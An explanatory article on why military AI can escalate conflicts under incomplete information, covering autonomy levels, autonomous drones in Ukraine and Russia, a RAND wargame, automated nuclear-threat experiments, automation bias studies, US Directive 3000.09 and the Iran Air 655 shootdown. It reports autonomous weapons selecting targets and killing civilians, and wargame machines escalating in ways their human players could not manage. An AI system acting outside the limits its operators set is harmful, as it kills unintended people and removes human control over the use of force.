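# Why military AI overreacts to incomplete information, and why automated de-escalation is hard

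## What escalation and autonomy mean, and where military AI acts today

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for many jobs, from steering a drone over its last few hundred metres to sorting intelligence reports for a headquarters. Some of these systems may use force, or recommend it, within limits that a commander sets beforehand. They work from partial data, such as a radar return that gives an aircraft's speed and height but not its pilot's orders, or a camera image that shows a truck but not its cargo. From such data the system, or the person relying on it, has to judge whether an attack is coming, where an error can start or widen a fight, and later whether the danger has passed, where an error can prolong one.

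The problem is older than machine learning. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to Arab News, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass the alert on as a confirmed strike, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. A Soviet launch that night would have been an overreaction, meaning the use of more force than the evidence and the consequences of error justify at the time of decision. Because the definition depends on what was known at the time, a shot at an aircraft that turns out to be harmless may have been reasonable, and a shot at a real attacker may have been reckless.

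### Escalation, hostile acts and hostile intent

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Intensity rises with heavier weapons or more strikes, and scope widens with new territory, new kinds of target or new participants. For example, an air force may regard bombing a radar station as routine, while the country that owns the radar sees the attack as much more serious because it also uses the radar to watch for nuclear missiles.

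Escalation is deliberate when a government intensifies or widens a conflict on purpose, as Germany did in 1917 when it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that this would probably bring in the United States. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In autumn 1950, United Nations forces advanced through Korea toward the Chinese border, and China responded by intervening, which Washington had thought unlikely. Accidental escalation comes from an event nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken attack. German bombers hit London in August 1940, probably because of a navigation error. Britain raided Berlin in reply, and within weeks Germany had shifted its main air effort to London.

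The difference between accidental and inadvertent escalation matters in practice to someone designing an automated weapon. Better engineering makes malfunctions rarer, but it does little to prevent escalation when a weapon works exactly as specified and the opponent misreads its action.

Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described one with 44 rungs, from a crisis mostly for show to all-out nuclear war. Analysts can use a ladder to rank actions by severity, which helps them score crisis simulations. These are wargames in which people or AI models choose actions for states or commanders in an invented crisis. A ladder can also mislead, because two opponents may rank the same actions differently. De-escalation means lowering the intensity of a conflict by using less force, pausing, conceding something or ending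 the fight. It depends as much as escalation does on how the other side interprets an action. An enemy may see a pause as an offer or as a chance to reload.

Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may shoot, commonly distinguish a hostile act from hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack already under way, such as a missile in flight. Hostile intent means that another party is judged to be about to attack. A crew or a computer can't observe intent directly and must infer it from observable cues such as speed, heading, radio silence or a message. Waiting for a hostile act may leave a defender no time to respond, but firing on presumed intent will sometimes kill people who had no intention of attacking.

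### How much the machine may do alone

A system's level of autonomy is what it may do without a person's approval, and within what limits of place, time and target. At the most restrictive level, a person approves each engagement. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* describes a new Ukrainian interceptor that works this way against the Shahed, a long-range strike drone that Russia uses in large numbers. The operator watches the targets move in real time, selects one and gives the command to engage. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, recognises it and homes in without further help. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said 95 per cent of the whole process was automated, but the operator still decides whether to attack.

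At the next level, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action. In automatic mode, the American Patriot air-defence system fires at tracks its software has classified as threats unless an operator stops it. At the highest level of autonomy, no person takes part after launch. The weapon searches an area, selects a target and strikes it, and nobody can call it back. A Russian drone that exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had this level of autonomy, if Ukrainian investigators have interpreted its wreckage correctly.

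These levels are a rough guide to danger at best. A gun that fires without approval, but only at incoming rockets and only over its own ship, has little opportunity to start a conflict. A person who approves every strike may add little safety if the targets come too fast to check. War on the Rocks (2026) cites accounts from Gaza of officers spending about 20 seconds on a target that an algorithm had identified. The limits on place, time and target, and the time available for each approval, are as useful for judging a system as its formal level.

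### Three kinds of system

Rule-based air defence is the oldest of these systems. It takes in radar tracks (position, speed, heading and altitude) and the replies to a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Engineers write rules that use these inputs to label each track, for example by specifying the dive angle and speed of a certain type of missile. The system ranks the threats, recommends an engagement and, in some modes, fires. The same inputs always produce the same label, so investigators can trace a mistake to a rule or to a situation that the rules did not cover.

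A drone with learned target recognition uses a model trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise targets such as tanks. The model steers the drone onto whatever in its camera images matches the patterns it has learned. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied the effect of this technology using dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), CSIS found that automatic guidance over the last stretch of flight raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones can often do what would otherwise take eight or nine. Hit rates rose largely because the guidance doesn't need a steady radio link or a skilled pilot, both of which are often missing at the front. Recognition range has grown from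 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and a guidance module costs as little as $50 to $100.

Such a model is good at sorting objects into categories such as "truck", but "truck about to attack" is not one of them. Whoever launches the drone has already judged the intent of everything in the search area that fits the category. The model is also subject to distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those in which it is used.

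Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in text such as intelligence reports, intercepted messages, orders or a description of a crisis. They return text such as a summary, a list of options, a proposed target or a full plan. They cannot launch anything unless someone connects them to software that can, and they influence decisions through the officer who reads their output. War on the Rocks describes general-purpose models as already in wide use for gathering threat intelligence and informing targeting, and mentions reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, to support military action in Venezuela. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military, has a similar advisory role. It combines battlefield data and helps identify targets.

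Of these three systems, only the language model can weigh a threatening message against a conciliatory one and write out reasons for a strike or for patience. It is therefore the only one that could reason about de-escalation in any broad sense, and the only one that can present a wrong premise persuasively.

### What is in use in late 2026

CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield, meaning systems that find, select and engage targets on their own. Later reports cast doubt on that finding, though the evidence behind them varies widely.

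The first surfaced on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar with no human oversight, in a test around mid-2024. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the original *New Scientist* report, describes the test. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which they attacked anything their recognition software picked out in a set area. Operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent in afterwards found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

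Almost all of this comes from Kokhanovskyy, who works in the drone business and was speaking at a press event. The test is plausible, since its components all exist, but the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and no recording of the attack exists. The Ukrainian defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this was why nobody had used the method on a large scale. An officer from an unconnected drone regiment told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator in control.

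The Zaporizhzhia case is much better documented. In a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes a small Russian drone that came down near a gas station on 6 July, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Human operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, but Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that it then selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. They based this on drones recovered in the city, which had no antennas for remote control and carried a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The data on the computer were not encrypted, and investigators found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

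The items on that list are not equally strong evidence. A missing antenna proves little, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, because a drone on a preprogrammed route doesn't need one either. The computer alone is also weak evidence, because it costs a few hundred dollars and Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The case for autonomous target selection therefore depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but outsiders have not published. Nvidia confirmed that the computer was its product from photographs that reporters took inside other recovered drones. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly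 Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Most other coverage, including Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), repeats the New York Times's reporting and so adds no independent confirmation.

Even on the Ukrainian account, this drone killed civilians because of a bad choice of target and poor flying, not because it misjudged an enemy's intent. People chose a civilian gas station as the destination and trained the software to look for fuel tanks, and the drone then failed to get around a building.

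Ukraine is moving the same way. Fedorov, by then out of office, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system of its own. Gizmodo reports that the tests took place in Crimea and that, according to Fedorov, no civilians died. An admission from a former minister is stronger evidence than a developer's anecdote. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites experts who told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones toward a rough area over 100 miles away, where they identify and track targets themselves. It is unclear from that description whether a person still approves each strike.

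The Iran war is the largest example of advisory systems in use. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes in part to AI-assisted systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data, Arab News reports. He said the tools cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. His statement officially confirms the use of AI, but the quality of the human decisions remains his own assertion.

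An American attack hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. Washington has not disclosed whether AI played a part, according to Arab News. War on the Rocks writes that an algorithm reportedly identified the target, that the data were allegedly out of date and that human review failed to catch the error. The two accounts are compatible, but only the deaths and the American origin of the strike are established. If the data were out of date, the reviewers approved the strike using the same old information as the software, which did not include the fact they needed to catch the error.

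No public case shows an autonomous system causing escalation between states. The events of 2026 all took place in wars that governments had already chosen to fight, and neither side is known to have widened its war because of them. This is only weakly reassuring, because fully autonomous weapons are few and recent and, according to Small Wars Journal, may leave no operator logs or video. The Ukrainian test took about two years to become public, so an autonomous system could have caused escalation without outsiders learning of it.

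Analysts disagree about whether military AI will make escalation more or less likely. One concern, raised in Small Wars Journal, is that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will automate their defences in response, and the two sets of software could then escalate against each other as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. Another, raised in War on the Rocks, is that commanders who rely on machine advice at a growing pace may escalate inadvertently. Others expect AI to calm crises. They argue that leaders strike early when they fear what they cannot see, and that better sensors and quicker analysis reduce how much is unknown. Kramer reports a related view that a weapon able to examine its target before striking is safer than a shell that cannot. Wargames have explored both possibilities, including one by the RAND Corporation in 2020 and a CSIS series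 on algorithms and deterrence. Much depends on how the time saved by faster analysis is used. A commander who gets a clear picture in seconds could spend the next hour checking it or calling the other side, but an opponent with the same tools may act before the hour is up.

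## Choosing how much the machine may do without a person

A commander chooses a level of autonomy for the situation that seems likely, but the setting still applies if the situation changes. Suppose a frigate's captain expects a missile raid and switches the ship's air defences to automatic, so that they fire at fast, low contacts unless someone stops them. This is sensible for the raid, but two hours later the raid is over and a neutral country's patrol aircraft flies in low to look for survivors. The order is still in force, so the system determines whether to fire at the aircraft, even though the captain had only missiles in mind when giving the order.

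An order to attack can go out of date within minutes. In the test near Chasiv Yar that a Ukrainian developer described, the drones flew for about ten minutes before they began attacking whatever their software recognised. A truck doing 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in that time, so a search area that was clear of civilians at launch may not be clear when the drones arrive. The problem resembles distribution shift, except that the order is out of date while the software may be working perfectly.

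### What has to be fixed in advance

Most discussions of autonomy sort weapons by a person's place in a decision loop. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, drew up the best-known version, which the journal article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) sets out. A human is in the loop when approving each attack, and on the loop when holding only a veto. These labels tell a commander who starts an attack, but they leave open most of what determines the harm a setting can do once circumstances change. Someone has to fix at least the following:

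- The area in which the system may search and fire. A ship can confine its guns to its own approaches, whereas a drone's search box may take in a road that civilians use later in the day.
- How long the permission lasts. Without an end time it can outlive its reason, and a weapon out of radio contact can't receive a new order.
- The class of target. "Objects diving at this ship faster than 250 metres per second" is narrow. "Vehicles" takes in ambulances.
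- The number of engagements before a person has to renew the permission. A faulty rule tends to produce the same mistake again and again, and a cap limits how often.
- Who may change the setting, in which direction and how fast. If only a distant headquarters can lower it, an officer on the spot who sees that the danger has passed has to wait while the machine keeps its permission to fire.

Limits on how long a system may run on automatic and how many times it may fire matter even when the software stays the same. A system that wrongly fires at one harmless contact in a thousand, and meets ten such contacts an hour, would have about a 1 per cent chance of firing wrongly in a single hour. Left on automatic for 30 days, it would meet 7,200 harmless contacts and could be expected to fire at about seven of them. A cap of two engagements would return control to a person after the second shot.

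Tightening one limit doesn't necessarily tighten the others. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, given the risk of escalation and the opacity of advanced AI models. It expects policymakers to restrict these weapons to missions such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. A minefield is tightly limited in area but can be very loosely limited in time. Unless the mines have a timer or can receive a command, those laid at the height of a crisis will still be armed during negotiations.

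The last item on the list, authority over the setting, is also the one that two offices are most likely to leave to each other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* raises the possibility that policymakers and commanders will have different ideas of what an autonomous weapon can do. A minister may then approve "automatic mode" believing it covers only incoming missiles, while the crew knows it also covers aircraft.

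### Settings as signals

Deciding how much a machine may do without a person becomes harder when the enemy is watching. In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues based partly on a wargame. Until then, deterrence had meant people trying to dissuade other people. The researchers examined what happens when machines make some of the decisions, and do so faster than people can.

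Wong described the game in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). It was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. As the conflict developed, players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. The fighting escalated until people died, although the designers had speculated beforehand that robots might simply destroy each other while nobody cared or even noticed. Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. The machines had escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage, and the report attributes this inadvertent escalation to the systems' speed.

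The trouble seems to be that one control serves two purposes. A player who raises the level of autonomy is telling the other government that the player's own side is serious and ready to let the machines fight. But the same action also lets the machines fire at the next contact that meets their criteria. The message takes hours to work, because people have to notice it, discuss it and decide whether to back off, while the permission takes effect at once. If a contact appears in between, the shooting starts before the warning can work. This was inadvertent escalation that happened without a malfunction.

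Other lessons from the RAND report complicate the case for replacing crews with machines. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker who sinks a ship with people aboard has to expect a harsher reply, which fits with how much the first deaths changed the course of the wargame. But the report found that an ally may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker security commitment. It also judged that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

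RAND called the report exploratory, and it should be read that way. The designers of a game about future weapons have to assume how those weapons will behave, and a surprising result may come from those assumptions. One game also can't show how often real systems would escalate. The report's most useful finding is that players used their control over the weapons' autonomy to send messages. Believing that real governments would do the same doesn't require any assumptions about future technology. RAND recommended assessing how escalatory new systems and operating concepts are, and running more scenarios.

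### Threats that a computer would carry out

Signalling with autonomy has a respectable theory behind it. Strategists compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver sees that only they can still swerve. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state would be close to suicide, so the other side may not believe the threat. A computer that will launch regardless could make it believable.

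*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026; earlier version released in May 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Europe at the first sign that the alliance is using missiles or strike aircraft against the invading forces. In one version of the scenario, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is switched on.

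| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Expected risk of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher if automated | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 per cent | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
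| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference, about 39 per cent either way | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz told readers of the automated version that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the two later experiments because a real system might have an override. Unlike the public, the 117 politicians each read both versions, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups.

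The politicians thought an automated threat no more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The politicians may have been less sure of their estimate because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so chose the safer course. Or they may have thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The study can't show which explanation is right, and the second has little to do with whether the threat is believable. Since politicians are closer to the decision than the public is, the evidence for the steering-wheel theory is weaker than the 12-point figure suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that, without an effect on credibility, the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

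In exchange for any added credibility, a government gives up the ability to change its mind. The threat works because nobody can stop the launch, so nobody can stop it when the sensors are wrong either, as the Soviet sensors were in Petrov's case. In the Estonian scenario, even correct sensors could lead to a deadly mistake, because deploying strike aircraft is enough to trigger the launch, and air forces deploy them for exercises, for patrols and as a warning. The public recognized this danger and rated an accident as much more likely. A reckless government might count that fear as an advantage, since it gives the other side one more reason to retreat. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not an argument for building such a system.

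Most limits that would make an automated setting safer also weaken it as a threat. If the machine's permission to act alone expires at midnight, the enemy can wait until then, and if a person can override the machine, the enemy knows that someone can still back down. A designer therefore has to know what the setting is for before deciding how to limit it. Tight limits do little harm if the setting is there to shoot down missiles, but if a government wants it as a display of resolve, the people making the display will resist every limit.

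To deter an enemy, a government must also show it that the setting exists. An opponent can photograph a carrier leaving port but can't see a software mode from outside. The participants in Britain had intelligence agencies to confirm the setting. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a real government might stage a demonstration or issue public and private statements, and they leave for later research how an adversary in doubt would respond. If nobody believed the government, it would face all the danger of the automated setting without gaining any deterrence.

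### Whether a person's approval is a remedy

The usual answer is to keep a person in charge of each use of force. How much this helps depends on whether that person can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Psychologists describe two ways people fail at this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the American warship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

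Their own experiment tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had been to university, drawn from a 2022 survey of nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft often hidden. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still being tested.

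The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. They rejected correct advice almost as often as the public did, at 44.4 per cent against 45.1 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was a person or a machine made little difference to them. The public in this sample hardly reacted to either description. The cadets' response to testing is encouraging, because evidence of testing should influence them.

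These percentages need careful interpretation. The cadets had about 519 easy trials with AI advice (236 people, five easy trials each, AI advice in 44 per cent of them), and Kahn and colleagues count 516. Their total therefore seems to include nearly every such trial, whether the advice was right or wrong and whether or not it contradicted the participant. Since they define "following" advice as switching to it, a cadet who was right from the start and got matching advice from the AI would apparently count as having rejected good advice. That would make the 44 per cent a poor measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues concede that it can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

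The study's statistical model gives a better figure for automation bias. It uses only trials where the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following the bad advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The picture in those trials contained everything needed to catch the error.

Training may explain the difference between the groups, as Kahn and colleagues propose, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. They had volunteered in return for a little course credit. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI. The model adjusts for the practice scores, but not for every difference between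 West Point cadets and other students.

More important for weapons, participants in the experiment committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, which encouraged independent thought. An officer approving strikes often sees the machine's proposal first and may never form a separate opinion. The study also left out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Both points suggest that the rate of automation bias in a real command post could be higher than 8 per cent.

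More reliable software may make the problem even worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to examine the next one closely, and so is less likely to notice if a change in the enemy's behaviour has made it wrong.

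Human review also depends on workload. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that new AI tools sped up a command staff's decisions seven-fold in a US Air Force wargame. Faster staff work could free time for checking, but in practice it may just raise the number of targets. The thousand strikes that US Central Command claimed for the first day of the Iran war come to one every 86 seconds, so careful review would have required many reviewers working in parallel.

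However, haste may not be the main fault. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts from Gaza that officers had only seconds for each target were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had agreed to accept from the software. If that is right, people made the decisive choice when they wrote the rules of engagement, before any officer approved a target, and a stricter rule would have changed more than a more attentive officer at the screen.

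None of this shows how an officer responds in a crisis when a machine recommends a strike and the evidence is ambiguous. CSIS ran randomised crisis games in early 2023, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*, but they varied what players knew about a rival's AI and gave nobody machine advice to accept or refuse. The US Army has tried out generative AI on its planning staffs for several years, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call its true effect on human thinking and decisions "unexplored". The West Point figures don't transfer directly, because identifying an aircraft's tail has a right answer, while its pilot's intent may be unknowable at the time.

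### What American policy requires

The United States has had written rules on these choices since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense last updated the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does. A commander who sets the limits and then lets the machine fire may satisfy the rule. The directive also requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended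 must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them.

Weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people.

Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate such weapons remain responsible for using them with appropriate care and following the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagement". The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The directive lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield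 situations among the causes. The last of these is the problem of the outdated setting, but the definition covers only part of that problem, because machines in the RAND game could hit exactly the targets their operators had authorised and still cause an escalation that nobody wanted.

The 2023 rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development in it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because officials and critics routinely confuse semi-autonomous,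 operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon is considering a larger role for AI in targeting, according to a doctrine document that the military revised in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document describes humans as initiating actions today and envisions a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present and the document a possible future, so the two statements are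 consistent. But someone will have to define "critical", and if people monitored actions instead of approving them, the military would have to rely much more on limits fixed in advance.

The directive regulates only how the United States develops, approves and uses weapons. It gives a captain little help in deciding when to switch out of automatic mode during a period of tension. It also does not clearly cover software that only proposes targets, since a person still fires the weapon. CSIS wants the directive to define the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons and decision-support software both open new paths to nuclear escalation, and that the main international efforts to reduce the risk do not adequately address either.

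### When there is no time to ask

Anyone who has to defend a ship will object that there isn't time for a person to approve each shot. A missile that comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in 33 seconds at 900. If a person needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, ten of the slower missiles arriving together would take 200 seconds to approve, and half of them would hit the ship before a person could approve shots at them. Requiring human approval here means accepting casualties for a check that can't be finished in time.

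The objection is correct for the case it describes, and the American exemption for supervised defences allows for it. But that doesn't mean the machine needs general permission to fire. The captain can't examine each missile, but can decide the day before that the system may engage only objects on a collision course with the ship, above a certain speed and within a certain distance, during a six-hour period and with no more than a set number of shots. Because the captain sets these limits in advance, they take no time during the attack. They would have protected the patrol aircraft in the opening example, which was flying low but slowly and not on a collision course. They won't protect everyone, because a system can misread speed and course, as the Patriot's errors in 2003 showed.

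A navy can also recover some of the missing time with airborne radar. A radar that picks up the slower missile at 150 kilometres gives the crew more than eight minutes, enough for a person to consider the first few contacts. Airborne radar costs money and puts an aircraft at risk, so a navy may reasonably decide against it. It should then treat the automatic setting as partly a result of that decision.

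People also sometimes use time pressure to justify more automation than it requires. A defender has only seconds to shoot down a missile, but can usually wait to strike the aircraft, ship or base that launched it. That counterattack is also much more likely to widen a war than an interception over one's own ship. A system can therefore have permission to intercept while a person decides whether to strike back. This division is hardest to accept when the launcher is about to fire again, because each minute of deliberation may allow another salvo. Even so, the urgency of interception doesn't by itself justify automating the counterattack.

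Those who favour automating nuclear retaliation make the same argument. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it: hypersonic and stealthy weapons could destroy a government's command system before anyone can order a reply, so a machine should guarantee the reply. The Soviet Union had this fear and built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It then checked whether the link to the leadership still worked, and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker only if the link was dead. Its designers made it wait for a hostile act, whereas the system in the Estonian scenario responds to the movement of aircraft. Despite the shortage of time, they also left the final decision to launch to a person.

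Limits fixed in advance also have drawbacks. An enemy who learns that the guns ignore slow contacts will send slow ones, as Russia and Ukraine both do with cheap propeller drones. If the number of engagements is capped, decoys can use them up, and a permission that expires in the middle of a raid leaves the crew exposed. An officer can renew the permission every six hours, for example, but this is a useful check only if the officer has fresh information that the machine lacks. Getting that information is harder with uncrewed forces. Breaking Defense, reporting on a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea, notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive even when the link is working.

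The right limits will also change with experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the relation between AI and stability may change as armed forces learn more about the systems they use. A navy with ten years of records on one system in one sea has grounds for letting that system do more there without a person. It has much weaker grounds for doing so in a new sea against a new opponent, and a crisis is likely to involve both.

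## Specifying the cues a system must read, and how it misreads them

An order to fire only at fast objects on a collision course protects harmless aircraft only if the system measures speed and course correctly and harmless aircraft do not fly fast and straight at the ship. Whoever writes such an order chooses the cues from which a machine or its crew will infer intent, and with each cue assumes that attackers will keep behaving differently from everyone else.

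On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The failure is unusually well documented. The ship's computers recorded their data second by second, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares those recordings with what the crew reported and remembered.

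### One contact, from radar return to missile

The ship's combat system, Aegis, linked its radar, computers and weapons. At 0647 Greenwich time the radar detected an object 47 nautical miles away. A single radar return shows only where something is at one instant, so the computer joined successive returns into a track, numbered it 4131 and calculated its course and speed. The track described only the aircraft's motion and left out its airline markings and flight plan. The motion data was accurate, and the recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

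The crew then had to classify the track. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that aircraft answer automatically, in one of several modes. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, with the code its control tower had assigned. But one operator's console also registered a momentary Mode II reply, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield that Flight 655 had just left. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the operator's query stayed pointed at the airfield unless he moved it by hand. The crew changed the track's label from "unidentified assumed hostile" to "F-14".

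A label doesn't show the evidence behind it. Nobody reading "F-14" could tell that it depended on a reply that appeared only once. Patriot crews have the same problem. MIT Technology Review explains that their control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon looks the same whether the classification was easy or a close call.

The crew then had to infer intent. The aircraft was heading toward the ship and had not answered nine radio warnings. It had taken off 27 minutes late and was three or four miles from the center of its air corridor. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was well placed to guide an attack, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

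Several of these cues had ordinary explanations. Airliners often leave late, and five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency. The Vincennes had also moved to within a mile of the corridor's centreline, so any airliner on that route would have flown almost straight at it.

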